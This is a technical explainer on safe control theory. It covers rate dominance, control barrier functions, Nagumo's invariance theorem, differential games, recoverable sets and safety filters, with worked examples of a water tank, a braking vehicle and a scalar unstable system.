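# Rate dominance in safe control: when a fail-safe can restore a safety margin as fast as a hazard erodes it

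## What is being compared, and where does the idea come from?

Rate dominance is a condition on systems in which a hazard pushes towards harm and a protective mechanism of limited strength pushes back. It holds when, at every point where the safety margin has run out, the mechanism can restore the margin at least as fast as the worst permitted hazard can erode it. A system that meets the condition can stay out of harm indefinitely, without anyone having to predict what the hazard will do next. Engineers use versions of the condition in aircraft, road vehicles and spacecraft, and much recent work applies it to machines steered by neural networks.

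"Rate dominance" is a descriptive label, and the technical literature uses other names. Control theorists use the terms "robust invariance" and "robust control barrier functions". *Safety on the Fly* (2024), a paper on building protective filters while a machine runs, cites two works with "robust control barrier functions" in their titles. The same comparison of two speeds appears in the theory of differential games, where the harmful influence is an opposing player, and in work on resilience to lost actuators, where it is part of the machine.

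### A tank, an inlet and a drain

A tank has 60 litres of free capacity. An inlet outside the operator's control can add up to 3 litres of water a second, and a drain can remove water. The state of a system, x, is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For the tank, this is just the volume of water. The safe set contains every state in which no harm has yet occurred, which here means every volume up to the brim. The safety margin, h, is a function of the state that is positive inside the set the operator wants to keep the system in, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the tank, h can be the free capacity, which is 60 litres at the start and zero at the brim. The drain is the fail-safe, and its flow, u, has a limit. The inlet is the hazard, d, which is any input the fail-safe does not control, whether it comes from the weather, a broken part or an attacker.

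The outcome depends on two rates. The erosion rate, E, is the fastest that the hazard and the system's own drift together can lower the margin. For the tank, E is 3 litres a second. The restoration rate, R, is the fastest that the fail-safe can raise the margin. If the drain removes 5 litres a second, R exceeds E, and opening the drain frees 2 litres of capacity every second even if the inlet runs at full flow for ever. An operator who opens it with only one litre to spare still prevents an overflow. If the drain removes only 2 litres a second, the margin shrinks by 1 litre a second even with the drain fully open, and the tank overflows after 60 seconds, or after ten minutes if it has ten times the free capacity.

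The recoverable set contains the states from which the fail-safe can keep the system in the safe set forever, whatever the admissible hazard does. With the larger drain, it is the whole safe set. With the smaller drain, it is empty, even though nothing spills during the first minute. Most machines fall between these extremes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but which no brake can stop in time. The tank is simpler than the car because the drain changes free capacity directly, whereas a brake changes speed, which then affects the distance to the wall. The rates can also vary with the state. A gravity drain runs faster when the tank is fuller, so the comparison that matters is the one at the brim.

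Authors use different names for these sets. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls the no-harm region the "constraint set" and reserves "safe set" for a region inside it where suitable control can keep the system indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues make the same distinction. Under this definition, a car heading for the wall is already outside the safe set, though it would still be inside if "safe set" meant the whole no-harm region.

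### Three arrangements

In the tank, the inlet and the drain run at the same time. Likewise, an autopilot holding a course in a crosswind has to correct while the wind is still pushing. Nothing switches the hazard off in either case, so the restoration rate R has to be at least the erosion rate E for as long as both are acting.

The situation is different when a capable but unverified controller, such as a neural network, a large piece of software or a person, runs the system and a simpler, verified one can take over. Hobbs and colleagues describe an emergency over Arizona in May 2016, in which an F-16 student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three increasingly urgent commands to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System,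 installed on the jets since autumn 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Once the system took over, the pilot's inputs had no effect, so it did not have to counteract them. The outcome depended on how much height the aircraft had already lost and whether the rest was enough to pull out.

Engineers call the component that makes this decision a safety filter. It passes a proposed action if the system stays recoverable and otherwise replaces it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the filter does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, also treats safety filters as independent of the policy they supervise. This independence is the main reason to use a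 filter with a neural network that nobody can verify directly.

For the tank, a takeover means that an attacker holds the inlet open until a restart removes the attacker. If the drain stays shut, the operator has 20 seconds before an inflow of 3 litres a second uses up the 60-litre margin. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove a general form of this calculation for several linked subsystems. For each subsystem, they multiply the fastest rate at which hijacked inputs could lower the shared margin by the time the subsystem needs to recover. The whole system stays safe if the total loss does not exceed the initial margin. For example, if two inlets of 2 and 1 litres a second take 10 and 30 seconds to recover, the total loss is 20 + 30 = 50 litres, which is within the 60-litre margin.

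This result holds regardless of the order or overlap of the attacks. The proof requires that the ordinary controllers, left alone, rebuild a depleted margin within some fixed time, and that attackers seize each subsystem at most once before a pause of that length. The restoration rate therefore also determines how often the system can survive an attack. With the inlets shut, a drain that removes 5 litres per second takes 12 seconds to restore a 60-litre margin, while one that removes 2 litres per second takes 30.

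A hazard can also come from inside the machine, when some of its own actuators (its motors, thrusters or control surfaces) work against the rest. Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, were motivated by an incident in which the International Space Station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes because thrusters on its Nauka module could not be controlled. They call a system resilient if, for any undesirable inputs and any target state, some permitted control still drives the system to the target. Reaching any target differs from staying inside a safe set, but both depend on how strong the control is relative to the inputs working against it.

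When an actuator fails this way, its power is subtracted from the restoration rate and added to the erosion rate. Suppose the tank's inlet is sealed and its drain, which removes 5 litres a second, consists of two pumps, one removing 3 litres a second and the other 2. If the larger pump runs in reverse, the tank gains a net 1 litre a second and overflows after a minute. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (2020) makes the same kind of comparison for a simplified fighter jet with four actuators. The rudder's turning effect has a size of 0.8823 in the model's units, while the other actuators can produce at most 0.2805 + 0.2805 = 0.561, too little to counteract a rudder that is out of control. The canard, the small wing near the nose, is the only actuator whose loss of control the other three can counteract.

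Classical robust control deals with disturbances that are small compared with the actuators' own inputs and that the controller cannot observe. *Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators* (2021) contrasts these with the inputs of actuators the controller has lost control of, which can be as large as those of the remaining actuators but which the controller can read in real time. The fail-safe therefore faces a stronger hazard than in the classical case but has better information about it. Even a resilient system takes longer to reach its target and needs more energy after such a loss. Bouvier and Ornik bound the increase in time, and *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) proposes a measure of the additional energy.

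### From Nagumo to control barrier functions

In May 1942 Mitio Nagumo, a mathematician at the Imperial University of Osaka, presented a paper in German on differential equations. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated it into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Nagumo gave necessary and sufficient conditions for forward invariance, the property that a system starting in a set never leaves it. For a set with a smooth edge, the test depends only on the direction of motion at the edge. His equations included no controller or opponent. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) report in *Control Barrier Functions* that other mathematicians, including Bony and Brezis around 1970, rediscovered the result several times.

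Rufus Isaacs added the opponent when he developed the theory of differential games, in which two players with contrary aims steer the same system of differential equations. He did this work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation backed by the US Air Force. *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954) set out the formal definition, but according to Breitner, in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, the theory appeared only in internal RAND papers before 1965. In the preface to his 1965 book, Isaacs described control theory as, in effect, the one-player case. MacTutor, a history-of-mathematics archive, reprints the preface in *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, together with a review by John Bather, who singled out the treatment of the "neutral barrier" between the regions that each player dominates. If one player is the hazard and the other the fail-safe,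 that barrier is the edge of the recoverable set.

Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory, which dates from 1976, concerns systems that evolve under constraints they must never violate. Its central object is the viability kernel, the set of starting states from which at least one possible trajectory satisfies the constraints forever. One trajectory is enough when a controller can choose it, but safety against a hazard must hold whatever the hazard does. The recoverable set is therefore the set of states from which the fail-safe has, for every admissible hazard, some response that keeps the system within the constraints.

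Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004 for verifying hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. A certificate is a function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and whose rate of change rules out any crossing into the unsafe states. An engineer can use it to prove safety without computing every trajectory.

Control barrier functions turned the certificate into a way to choose actions. Ames and colleagues recount that an early version in effect required a control that never let the margin fall. The modern version lets the margin fall inside the safe set, but it limits how fast, and that limit reaches zero at the edge. In the tank example, the early rule would make the drain match the inlet from the first litre. The modern rule lets the tank begin to fill, so a filter based on it interferes much less with ordinary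 operation.

### Worst case and average case

The tank example assumes the inlet runs at its maximum rate, although a real inlet might rarely run that fast. Designing for the average inflow would allow a smaller and cheaper drain, but that drain would fail against an opponent who chooses when to act.

Isaacs met this problem at RAND, where the staff were looking for the best way to steer a missile towards an aircraft. Each scheme they proposed looked good until someone thought of a manoeuvre that beat it. He recalled that "the question was unanswerable unless one also asked" what the aircraft's best evasion would be, in a passage quoted in MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*. A steering method that works against typical flying is not guaranteed to work against a pilot who knows the method.

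Suppose records show that inflow to the tank averaged 1 litre a second over an hour, half of the 2 litres a second that the drain can remove. An inflow of 3 litres a second for 20 minutes, followed by 40 dry minutes, has the same average but floods the room after one minute. Someone who wanted a flood and knew the drain's capacity would choose a schedule like this. Past records also don't help much, because they describe the inflow before anyone was trying to overwhelm the drain.

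A worst-case bound avoids the difficulty because it does not depend on the inflow's schedule. The inflow adds at most 3 litres in any one second, so an open drain that removes 5 litres per second lowers the volume by at least 2 litres per second. This holds for bursts, steady flow and strategies nobody has thought of yet. It also requires no model of what the opponent knows or wants. Such a model would be the weakest part of any proof when the hazard is an attacker or a learned controller that optimises for its own goal.

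Probabilities remain useful when no one is causing the hazard deliberately. Hobbs and colleagues cite the standard in commercial aviation, which defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one with a probability of 10⁻⁹, about once in a billion flight hours. That is a sensible way to treat metal fatigue, but an attacker can deliberately cause a coincidence that chance would produce once in a billion hours, and the figure then has no bearing on the risk.

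Designing for the worst case can leave capacity idle for years. Badr and Al Maruf concede that a single worst-case rate for the whole margin can be too cautious. They divide the margin into bands and compute a rate for each, so they can accept slower recovery and still keep the guarantee. This refinement doesn't help if the worst-case bound itself is too low. An inlet that can deliver 6 litres a second outpaces the drain's 5 litres a second and can use up 60 litres of free capacity in a minute without any strategy.

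## What must hold at the edge of the safe set?

An operator can read both of the tank's rates off its pipes. The state of a vehicle or an aircraft has several components, and the margin depends on all of them, so comparing the rates takes some calculus.

### The two rates

Ames and colleagues describe a controlled system by dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Adding a term for the hazard gives

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + p(x)d.

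The drift, f(x), is how the state moves when neither input acts. The functions g(x) and p(x) determine how strongly, and in which directions, the fail-safe's input u and the hazard's input d push it. Both inputs have known limits. The gradient of the margin, ∇h, lists how fast the margin changes with each component of the state, so by the chain rule

dh/dt = ∇h·f + ∇h·g u + ∇h·p d.

The fail-safe can influence only the middle term and the hazard only the last one, so the restoration and erosion rates are

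R(x) = max over u of (∇h·g u)

E(x) = −∇h·f + max over d of (−∇h·p d)

When the fail-safe restores the margin as fast as possible and the hazard erodes it as fast as possible, the margin changes at the rate R − E. Rate dominance requires R(x) ≥ E(x) at every state where h(x) = 0.

For the tank, let x be the volume of water added, so that h = 60 − x, ∇h = −1 and dx/dt = d − u. The formulas give R = 5 and E = 3, as before. If the tank also leaked 1 litre a second through a crack, this drift would offset part of the inflow and E would fall to 2.

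### Why checking the edge is enough

Nagumo's theorem connects this comparison of rates to forward invariance. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, state it for a system dx/dt = F(x) and the set where h ≥ 0. Suppose exactly one solution starts from each state and the gradient of h is nowhere zero on the edge. Then the set is forward invariant if and only if ∇h·F ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

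To apply the theorem to a machine with a hazard, an engineer substitutes the fail-safe policy for u and an arbitrary admissible signal for d. If the policy achieves R at the edge and varies smoothly enough with the state, then dh/dt is at least R − E there. The system therefore stays in the set whatever the hazard does, provided R is at least E everywhere on the edge. If E exceeds R at some state on the edge, some hazard input lowers the margin there against every response, so no policy can preserve the set.

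The proof is short when R is strictly greater than E. A trajectory that leaves the set must pass through a last moment at which h = 0, after which h is immediately negative. But h is rising at that moment, so it is positive immediately afterwards, which is a contradiction. In the paper that Menner and Lavretsky translated, Nagumo shows that this version needs only continuous dynamics.

The case R = E needs more care, because a quantity whose rate of change is zero at one instant can still start to fall. Suppose the system has slipped outside the set and has a small deficit m = −h. If the gradient is not zero, some state on the edge lies at a distance of roughly m divided by the size of the gradient, and the margin is not falling at that state. If the dynamics are also Lipschitz, meaning that their values at two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states, then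 the deficit can grow no faster than Km for some constant K. It therefore never exceeds its starting value times e^(Kt). A system that starts in the set has a starting deficit of zero, so its deficit stays zero. Nagumo's own proof follows this line, with the distance to the set in place of m.

A set with corners has no single gradient at the corner. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) states the general version of the theorem, which requires the velocity at each edge state to lie in the set's tangent cone, roughly the directions that do not point out of the set. The paper then reduces this condition to the inequality above for a set defined by a single smooth margin.

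### Two systems that pass the test and still leave

Both assumptions in the theorem are necessary, as simple examples show. Consider a point that moves left at constant speed, dx/dt = −1, and must stay at or above zero. With the margin h = x, the system correctly fails the test. The margin h = x³ describes the same safe set, but its gradient, 3x², is zero at the edge. The margin's rate of change there is also zero, so the system passes the test even though the point crosses zero without slowing. Konda and colleagues use this example to show why the theorem excludes vanishing gradients.

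The proof fails at the step that bounds the growth of the deficit. At x = −0.1 the deficit is 0.001 and grows by 0.03 per second, which is 30 times its own size. At x = −0.01 it grows by 300 times its own size per second, and this ratio increases without limit closer to the edge, so no constant K can bound it.

The other example keeps the well-behaved margin h = x and changes the dynamics to dx/dt = −√|x|. The speed at zero is zero, so the system again passes the test. From zero, one solution stays there forever, another leaves immediately along x = −t²/4, and others stay at zero for any length of time before leaving. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009), a tutorial on such equations, gives the mirror image, dx/dt = √|x|, as a system with infinitely many solutions from zero. The square root is continuous but not Lipschitz at zero, because its slope there is infinite.

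For dynamics that are merely continuous, Nagumo's condition guarantees only that at least one solution stays in the set. *Mathematical analysis of modified level-set equations* (2023) gives an example in which one solution remains at zero while another departs. This guarantee is of little use for safety because the machine may follow a solution that leaves the set.

Few machines have a square root in their drift, but a fail-safe can introduce similar behaviour because its policy becomes part of the dynamics. Many policies solve an optimisation problem at every instant, and the solution can change very steeply, or even jump, as the state changes. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (2023) collects conditions for invariance that still apply when the system's solutions are not unique. One condition, proved by Konda and colleagues, compares the margin h with a one-variable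 equation, dw/dt = −μ(w), that starts at zero. The set is invariant if no solution of that equation can become negative and the margin never falls faster than μ(h) anywhere in the region under study. This test needs no assumption about the gradient. The cubic margin correctly fails it, because its comparison equation has the solution w = −t³, which becomes negative.

Requiring R to exceed E strictly also rules out both examples, since in each the margin's rate of change at the edge is exactly zero. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) shows that a strict form of invariance corresponds to a strict form of the edge condition, and that this invariance survives small disturbances added to the dynamics. A designer who can keep R above E therefore avoids most of these difficulties.

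### Extending the condition inside the set

A condition that applies only at the edge can be used to prove that a set is safe, but a controller based on it performs poorly. The fail-safe would do nothing until the margin reached zero and would then have to act at full strength. Konda and colleagues warn that such a controller may be sensitive to model errors and sensor noise, and that its output may jump.

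Control barrier functions spread the intervention over the interior. In the version that accounts for a hazard, the condition is

R(x) − E(x) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may therefore fall at up to α(h), and at the edge the condition becomes R ≥ E again.

If α(h) = 0.1h for the tank and the assumed inflow is 3 litres a second, the margin may fall by 6 litres a second at 60 litres of free capacity. The drain can stay shut until 30 litres are left. It must remove at least 1 litre a second at 20 litres, at least 2 at 10 litres, and all 3 when the tank is full. With α(h) = 0.5h, the drain can stay shut until only 6 litres are left. The choice of α changes how early and how gently the fail-safe acts, but it can't make up for a drain that is unable to match the inflow when the tank is full.

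A safety filter can apply this inequality at every instant. Ames and colleagues' filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the main controller proposed. For a given state the inequality is linear in u, so this choice is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. They also report that a suitable α exists if the set is closed and bounded, its margin has a non-zero gradient on the edge, and some control law keeps the system inside. Under these conditions, adding the interior condition does not rule out any set that could already be kept safe.

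### Holding the edge and getting back to it

When R = E at the edge, the fail-safe can hold the system there, but it may be unable to bring the system back if an error pushes it outside. Konda and colleagues give a minimal example, dx/dt = x with the margin h = x. A system that starts at zero stays there, so the set is invariant, but one that starts a thousandth below zero moves away, and its deficit doubles about every 0.7 seconds.

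To return the system to the safe set, the fail-safe needs a surplus outside the set as well as on its edge. If R − E ≥ c > 0 at every state on the way back, the margin rises by at least c a second and the fail-safe recovers a deficit of m within m/c seconds. Suppose the tank's operator draws a warning line 10 litres below the brim, and a faulty gauge lets the water rise 6 litres above the line. With the inlet at its full flow of 3 litres a second, a drain that removes 5 litres a second has a surplus of 2 and brings the water back to the line in 3 seconds. A drain that removes exactly 3 litres a second stops the water from rising further but doesn't lower it.

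If the control barrier condition also applies outside the safe set, it requires a surplus of restoration over erosion there, because −α(h) is positive when h is negative. Cosner (2025) notes in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* that safety only requires the inequality to hold inside the set, and extends it outside so that the system returns after a disturbance. The return can be slow if the fail-safe does no more than the condition requires. With α(h) = 0.1h, the 6-litre excess would still be about 2.2 litres after ten seconds.

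### Choosing the margin for a braking vehicle

A vehicle is approaching an obstacle at v = 20 m/s. Its brakes can decelerate it at a rate u of up to 6 m/s², while a hazard, such as a downhill slope or an untrusted controller pressing the accelerator, can accelerate it at a rate d of up to 2 m/s². If s is the distance to the obstacle, then ds/dt = −v and dv/dt = d − u. This assumes the brakes act instantly, and any delay would add to the distances below.

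The obvious margin is the distance, h = s. Braking affects it only through the speed, so ∇h·g = 0. This gives R = 0 and E = 20. Stronger brakes would not help, because R would still be zero.

A better margin subtracts the distance the vehicle needs to stop. Against the worst push, full braking slows the vehicle by 6 − 2 = 4 m/s², so it stops in v²/(2·4) metres, which is 50 m at 20 m/s. The margin is then h = s − v²/(2·4), and at 20 m/s each m/s² of braking raises it by v/4 = 5 m/s. Full braking therefore restores the margin at 5 × 6 = 30 m/s. The vehicle's own motion erodes it at 20 m/s and the push at 5 × 2 = 10 m/s, which also totals 30 m/s. The two rates are equal at every speed, so the margin reaches zero at the last point where the vehicle can still stop.

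The number in the denominator is the deceleration the designer counts on. The table compares several choices at 20 m/s.

| Margin | Distance at which h = 0 | R | E | R − E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 m | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| s − v²/(2·5) | 40 m | 24 | 28 | −4 |
| s − v²/(2·4) | 50 m | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| s − v²/(2·3) | 66.7 m | 40 | 33.3 | 6.7 |

Assuming a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² is too optimistic, and the test detects the error. A value of 3 m/s² requires 16.7 m more road but provides a surplus, so a vehicle that starts braking somewhat late can still stop in time.

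The stopping distance depends on how much the braking exceeds the push, so it grows very quickly as the two get closer. It is 200 m with a push of 5 m/s², 400 m with 5.5 m/s², and 2 km with 5.9 m/s². At 6 m/s², no distance is enough. These figures hold only if the push stays within its stated bound.

The margin's relative degree is the number of times an engineer must differentiate it before the control input appears. The tank's free capacity has relative degree one, because the drain changes its rate directly. The vehicle's distance has relative degree two, as position constraints usually do, but the brakes appear in the first derivative of the corrected margin. *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints* (Spiller, Isbono and Schitz, 2025) uses the same correction in a form that keeps the sign of the speed, so that moving away from a limit adds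 to the margin.

Ames and colleagues describe another approach, the exponential control barrier function. For the vehicle, its first step limits the closing speed to a fixed fraction of the distance. If that fraction is 0.2 per second, the new margin is 0.2s − v. At 20 m/s, R is 6 and E is 0.2 × 20 + 2 = 6, so the condition just holds, but the vehicle must stay 100 m away instead of 50. Above 20 m/s, the margin erodes faster than the brakes can restore it. The general method assumes the actuators can deliver whatever acceleration it requires, so a designer has to check their limits separately.

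Hazards have a relative degree too, and it can be lower than that of the control. In *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025) give the example of one car following another. One disturbance, called matched, changes the follower's acceleration, as its engine and brakes do. Another, called unmatched, changes the gap between the cars directly. Even the strongest brakes may be unable to counter an unmatched disturbance. For example, a car that has stopped on a sheet of ice sliding toward an obstacle still approaches the obstacle at the speed of the ice.

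Sometimes no choice of margin helps. Cosner gives the example of a rock that is thrown off a cliff and must not hit the ground. The rock has no actuator, so R is zero for every possible margin.

### Who moves first

The definitions of R and E optimize the fail-safe input u and the hazard input d separately. This works because u and d appear in different terms of dh/dt, so the best choice of one does not depend on the other. In systems where the inputs interact, the result can depend on which input is chosen first.

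In a variant of the tank example, a pump that can move up to 5 litres a second in either direction replaces the drain, and an attacker can swap its wires to reverse every command. The inlet still adds 3 litres a second. An operator who can see the wiring can pump out 5 litres a second, so free capacity grows by 2 litres a second. An operator who must choose a command before the attacker chooses the wiring can do no better than switch the pump off, because the attacker could make any other command add water. With the pump off, free capacity shrinks by 3 litres a second.

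An operator who sees the attacker's choice of d before choosing u faces a min-max problem, in which the attacker minimises dh/dt over d, anticipating that the operator will then maximise it over u. An operator who commits first faces a max-min problem, whose value can never be higher. Isaacs's condition requires the two values to be equal at every state and for every possible gradient. If it holds, designers can use one comparison of rates regardless of who sees whose move. Otherwise, a fail-safe that cannot observe the hazard has to pass the stricter max-min test.

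For a single limit, Spiller and colleagues write their condition in min-max order, which lets the fail-safe choose its input in response to the disturbance. Their controller, however, needs one input that works against every admissible disturbance. The two requirements are equivalent in their system because the disturbance adds to the control. So with one margin and an additive hazard, measuring the hazard does not change whether the fail-safe can keep the system safe at the edge. It only lets the fail-safe intervene less when the hazard is weaker than its bound.

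### Several limits at once

Most machines have more than one limit, and a fail-safe that can keep a machine within each limit separately may not be able to keep it within all of them at once. A robot between two obstacles may be able to steer away from either one, but it can't steer away from both at the same time. Each margin has its own R and E, and achieving each R may require a different action.

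The conflict can arise well away from any edge. Suppose the tank's water must also stay above a lower limit, 60 litres below the brim, so that the drain's pump doesn't run dry. The drain can remove up to 5 litres a second, the inlet can add anything from 0 to 3, and the operator cannot see the inflow. The drain has an adequate setting at each limit taken alone. When the water is halfway between the limits, 30 litres from each, the interior condition with α(h) = 0.04h allows each margin to shrink by at most 1.2 litres a second. To protect the upper limit, the drain must therefore remove at least 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 litres a second, in case the inlet is fully open. To protect the lower limit, it must remove at most 1.2, in case the inlet is shut, so no setting satisfies both.

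A larger α removes the conflict. In this example α must be at least 3/60 = 0.05 per second, the range of possible inflows divided by the distance between the limits. A smaller α is more cautious, but it fails because it makes both protections act early, and in a narrow band they interfere with each other. An operator who could read the inflow would avoid the problem by matching it. With several limits, therefore, seeing the hazard before acting can matter even when the hazard only adds to the control.

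Spiller and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a machine that must stay between two moving limits while its control adjusts its acceleration. Let L be the distance between the limits, w the largest disturbance and a the deceleration that the control can guarantee against the worst disturbance. Each limit is enforceable by itself whenever a is positive. A control that satisfies both conditions always exists if the two limits use the same linear rule, α(h) = αh, and

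α ≥ 2w √(2/(La)).

The factor 2w appears because the controller has to allow for a full disturbance in one direction to protect one limit and in the opposite direction to protect the other.

A simulation tested the bound on a 1 kg aircraft that had to stay in a height band 20 m wide, climbing at 1 m/s, with disturbances of up to 5 m/s². The control could provide 5.13 m/s² in its weaker direction, which left a guaranteed deceleration of about 0.13 m/s². The bound then requires α to be at least 8.67. Every state in the protected set had a workable input when α was 8.7, but some had none when it was 2.0. In simulated flights with α too small, the aircraft left the band. Narrowing the band to 5 m would double the required α.

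The theorem covers motion along a single axis between limits that move together. Spiller and colleagues describe the general problem, with many margins, limited inputs and disturbances, as open. They list two common workarounds. Some designers combine the margins into one, but the methods of this kind that Spiller and colleagues review do not explicitly account for both input limits and disturbances. Others rank the constraints and let the filter relax the less important ones when they conflict. This always produces an action but loses the guarantee for any constraint that is relaxed. Ames and colleagues relax only the performance goal, such as a car's preferred cruising speed, and keep the safety condition strict.

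## Which states can the fail-safe still recover?

An engineer can compare R with E at the edge of a chosen set to check whether the fail-safe can keep the system inside it, but the comparison doesn't help with choosing the set. For the braking vehicle, the formula for stopping distance gave a good edge. Few machines have such a formula.

### Safe now and already lost

Take a system with one state variable,

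dx/dt = 0.5x + u + d, with |u| ≤ 4 and |d| ≤ 1,

in which harm begins when |x| passes 10. The drift, 0.5x, pushes the state away from zero and grows with distance, much as a tilting pole falls faster the more it leans. At x = 7 the drift contributes 3.5 and the worst hazard 1, while the fail-safe can subtract only 4. The state climbs at 0.5 a second, then faster, and passes 10 after 2.8 seconds. Nothing harmful has happened at x = 7, but the fail-safe can no longer prevent it. At x = 5 the same sum is 2.5 + 1 − 4 = −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the state moves back towards zero.

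The two effects balance when 0.5|x| + 1 = 4, which gives |x| = (4 − 1)/0.5 = 6. Comparing the rates gives the same result. If an engineer draws the edge at |x| = c and uses the margin h = c − |x|, then R is 4 and E is 0.5c + 1, so R is at least E exactly when c ≤ 6. The recoverable set is |x| ≤ 6, although harm starts only at 10. *Safety on the Fly* notes that the two boundaries may coincide when the control input has no limit.

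A system just past the point where the fail-safe can recover it can look safe for a long time. Full hazard carries the state past 10 in 0.6 seconds from x = 9, but takes 12 seconds from x = 6.01. An operator who watched only the distance to harm would see very little movement for most of those 12 seconds.

The recoverable set is known in viability theory as the discriminating kernel. The viability kernel, which leaves out the hazard, is |x| ≤ 4/0.5 = 8 for this system, so the hazard removes two units from each side of the recoverable set. A hazard of strength 4 would shrink the discriminating kernel to the single point x = 0, and a stronger one would leave it empty.

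The kernel contains the states that some fail-safe could recover, but a particular fail-safe may recover far fewer. Suppose the fail-safe pushes back in proportion to the state, u = −kx, up to its limit of 4. With k = 0.55 and no hazard, it brings the system back from anywhere below 8. But a steady hazard of 1 carries the same system from zero past 10 in about 11 seconds, because the fail-safe's push grows too slowly to stop it. Against a hazard of this size, any gain of at least 2/3 recovers the whole of |x| ≤ 6, and any smaller gain recovers nothing. The actuator is equally strong at either gain, so a test in calm conditions would not reveal the difference between k = 0.55 and k = 2/3.

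### Removing the lost states

A backward recursion finds the recoverable set exactly. It starts with every safe state and removes those from which the hazard can force an exit within one time step, whatever the fail-safe does. Removing these states shrinks the set, which can put other states within one step of the new edge, so the recursion repeats the test on the smaller set until a pass removes nothing.

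For the scalar system with one-second steps, each pass cuts the distance between the edge and 6 by about 40%. The middle column of the table shows the result.

| Passes | Edge when removing states from \|x\| ≤ 10 | Edge when adding states to \|x\| ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 8.43 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 7.47 | 4.53 |
| 5 | 6.33 | 5.67 |
| 10 | 6.03 | 5.97 |

Stopping this recursion early leaves a set that still contains states the fail-safe cannot recover. After five passes the edge is at 6.33, which means only that the fail-safe can delay harm for five seconds from there. The method in the right-hand column instead starts with a small set that the fail-safe can hold, here |x| ≤ 2, and adds the states from which the fail-safe can force the system into that set. Every intermediate set is therefore usable, though smaller than it could be.

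The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs method, which grew out of Isaacs's games, computes a number for each state instead of a yes or no. Let ℓ(x) be the margin to actual harm, which is 10 − |x| in the example. The value V(x, t) is the lowest ℓ that occurs between time t and a final time T when the fail-safe tries to keep that lowest point high and the hazard tries to bring it down. At time T, V equals ℓ. A solver then steps backwards in time using

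min{ ℓ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d of ∇V·(f + gu + pd) } = 0.

The first term stops V from exceeding the present margin. The max-min expression is R − E with V as the margin, so the solver compares the two rates at every state instead of along one proposed edge. The recoverable set consists of the states where V stays at or above zero however far back the solver goes. The gradient of V also gives a fail-safe policy, which is to apply the u that raises V fastest at each state.

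In the scalar example, a horizon of T seconds gives V = 10 − |x| up to |x| = 6, and V = 4 − (|x| − 6)e^(0.5T) beyond it. V reaches zero at |x| = 6 + 4e^(−0.5T), which agrees with the recursion. As the horizon grows, V falls without limit at any fixed |x| > 6 but stays at 4 at |x| = 6. In the limit, V is therefore discontinuous at the edge of the set, where a control barrier function needs a gradient, so an engineer has to describe the same set with a smoother margin before a filter can use it.

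Both methods are exact only up to the fineness of the grid on which a computer stores the states, and the memory and computation they need grow rapidly with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 grid points. Four variables need 100 million points, which take up less than a gigabyte of memory at eight bytes each, and six variables need eight terabytes. A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, has twelve variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn), so its grid would need 10²⁴ points. On every pass, the recursion also has to test the fail-safe's options against the hazard's at every point. *Safety on the Fly* puts the practical limit of grid solvers below five state variables. Neural networks can approximate V without a grid, but someone then has to verify the approximation.

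### Simulating a backup policy

When the exact set is too hard to compute, engineers usually use a smaller one built around a fail-safe they already have. The backup-set method starts with a small region, the backup set, where a simple backup policy can hold the system. For a drone, this might be the states near a steady hover. A computer simulates the backup policy for T seconds from the current state. That state belongs to the smaller set if the simulated path never leaves the safe set and ends inside the backup set. This method applies the procedure in the right-hand column of the table to one state at a time while the machine runs, so it doesn't require a stored grid.

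A filter built on this test also computes how a small change in the current state would shift the simulated path. It can then choose the action closest to the main controller's proposal that keeps the whole path acceptable. Because a computer checks the path only at separate moments, the test requires some extra margin to cover the gaps. If the state moves at up to 20 units a second and the margin changes by at most one unit per unit of movement, checks every 0.1 seconds require an extra margin of one unit.

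The simulation leaves out the hazard, because nobody knows in advance what it will do. Van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, surround the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain every disturbed path. If the disturbance never exceeds ξ and the dynamics under the backup policy have Lipschitz constant L, the two paths differ after τ seconds by at most

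δ(τ) = (ξ/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1).

The test then requires the margin along the simulated path to exceed zero by enough to cover δ(τ), and the path to end correspondingly deep inside the backup set. Van Wijk and colleagues prove that from any state that passes, some control keeps the disturbed system safe.

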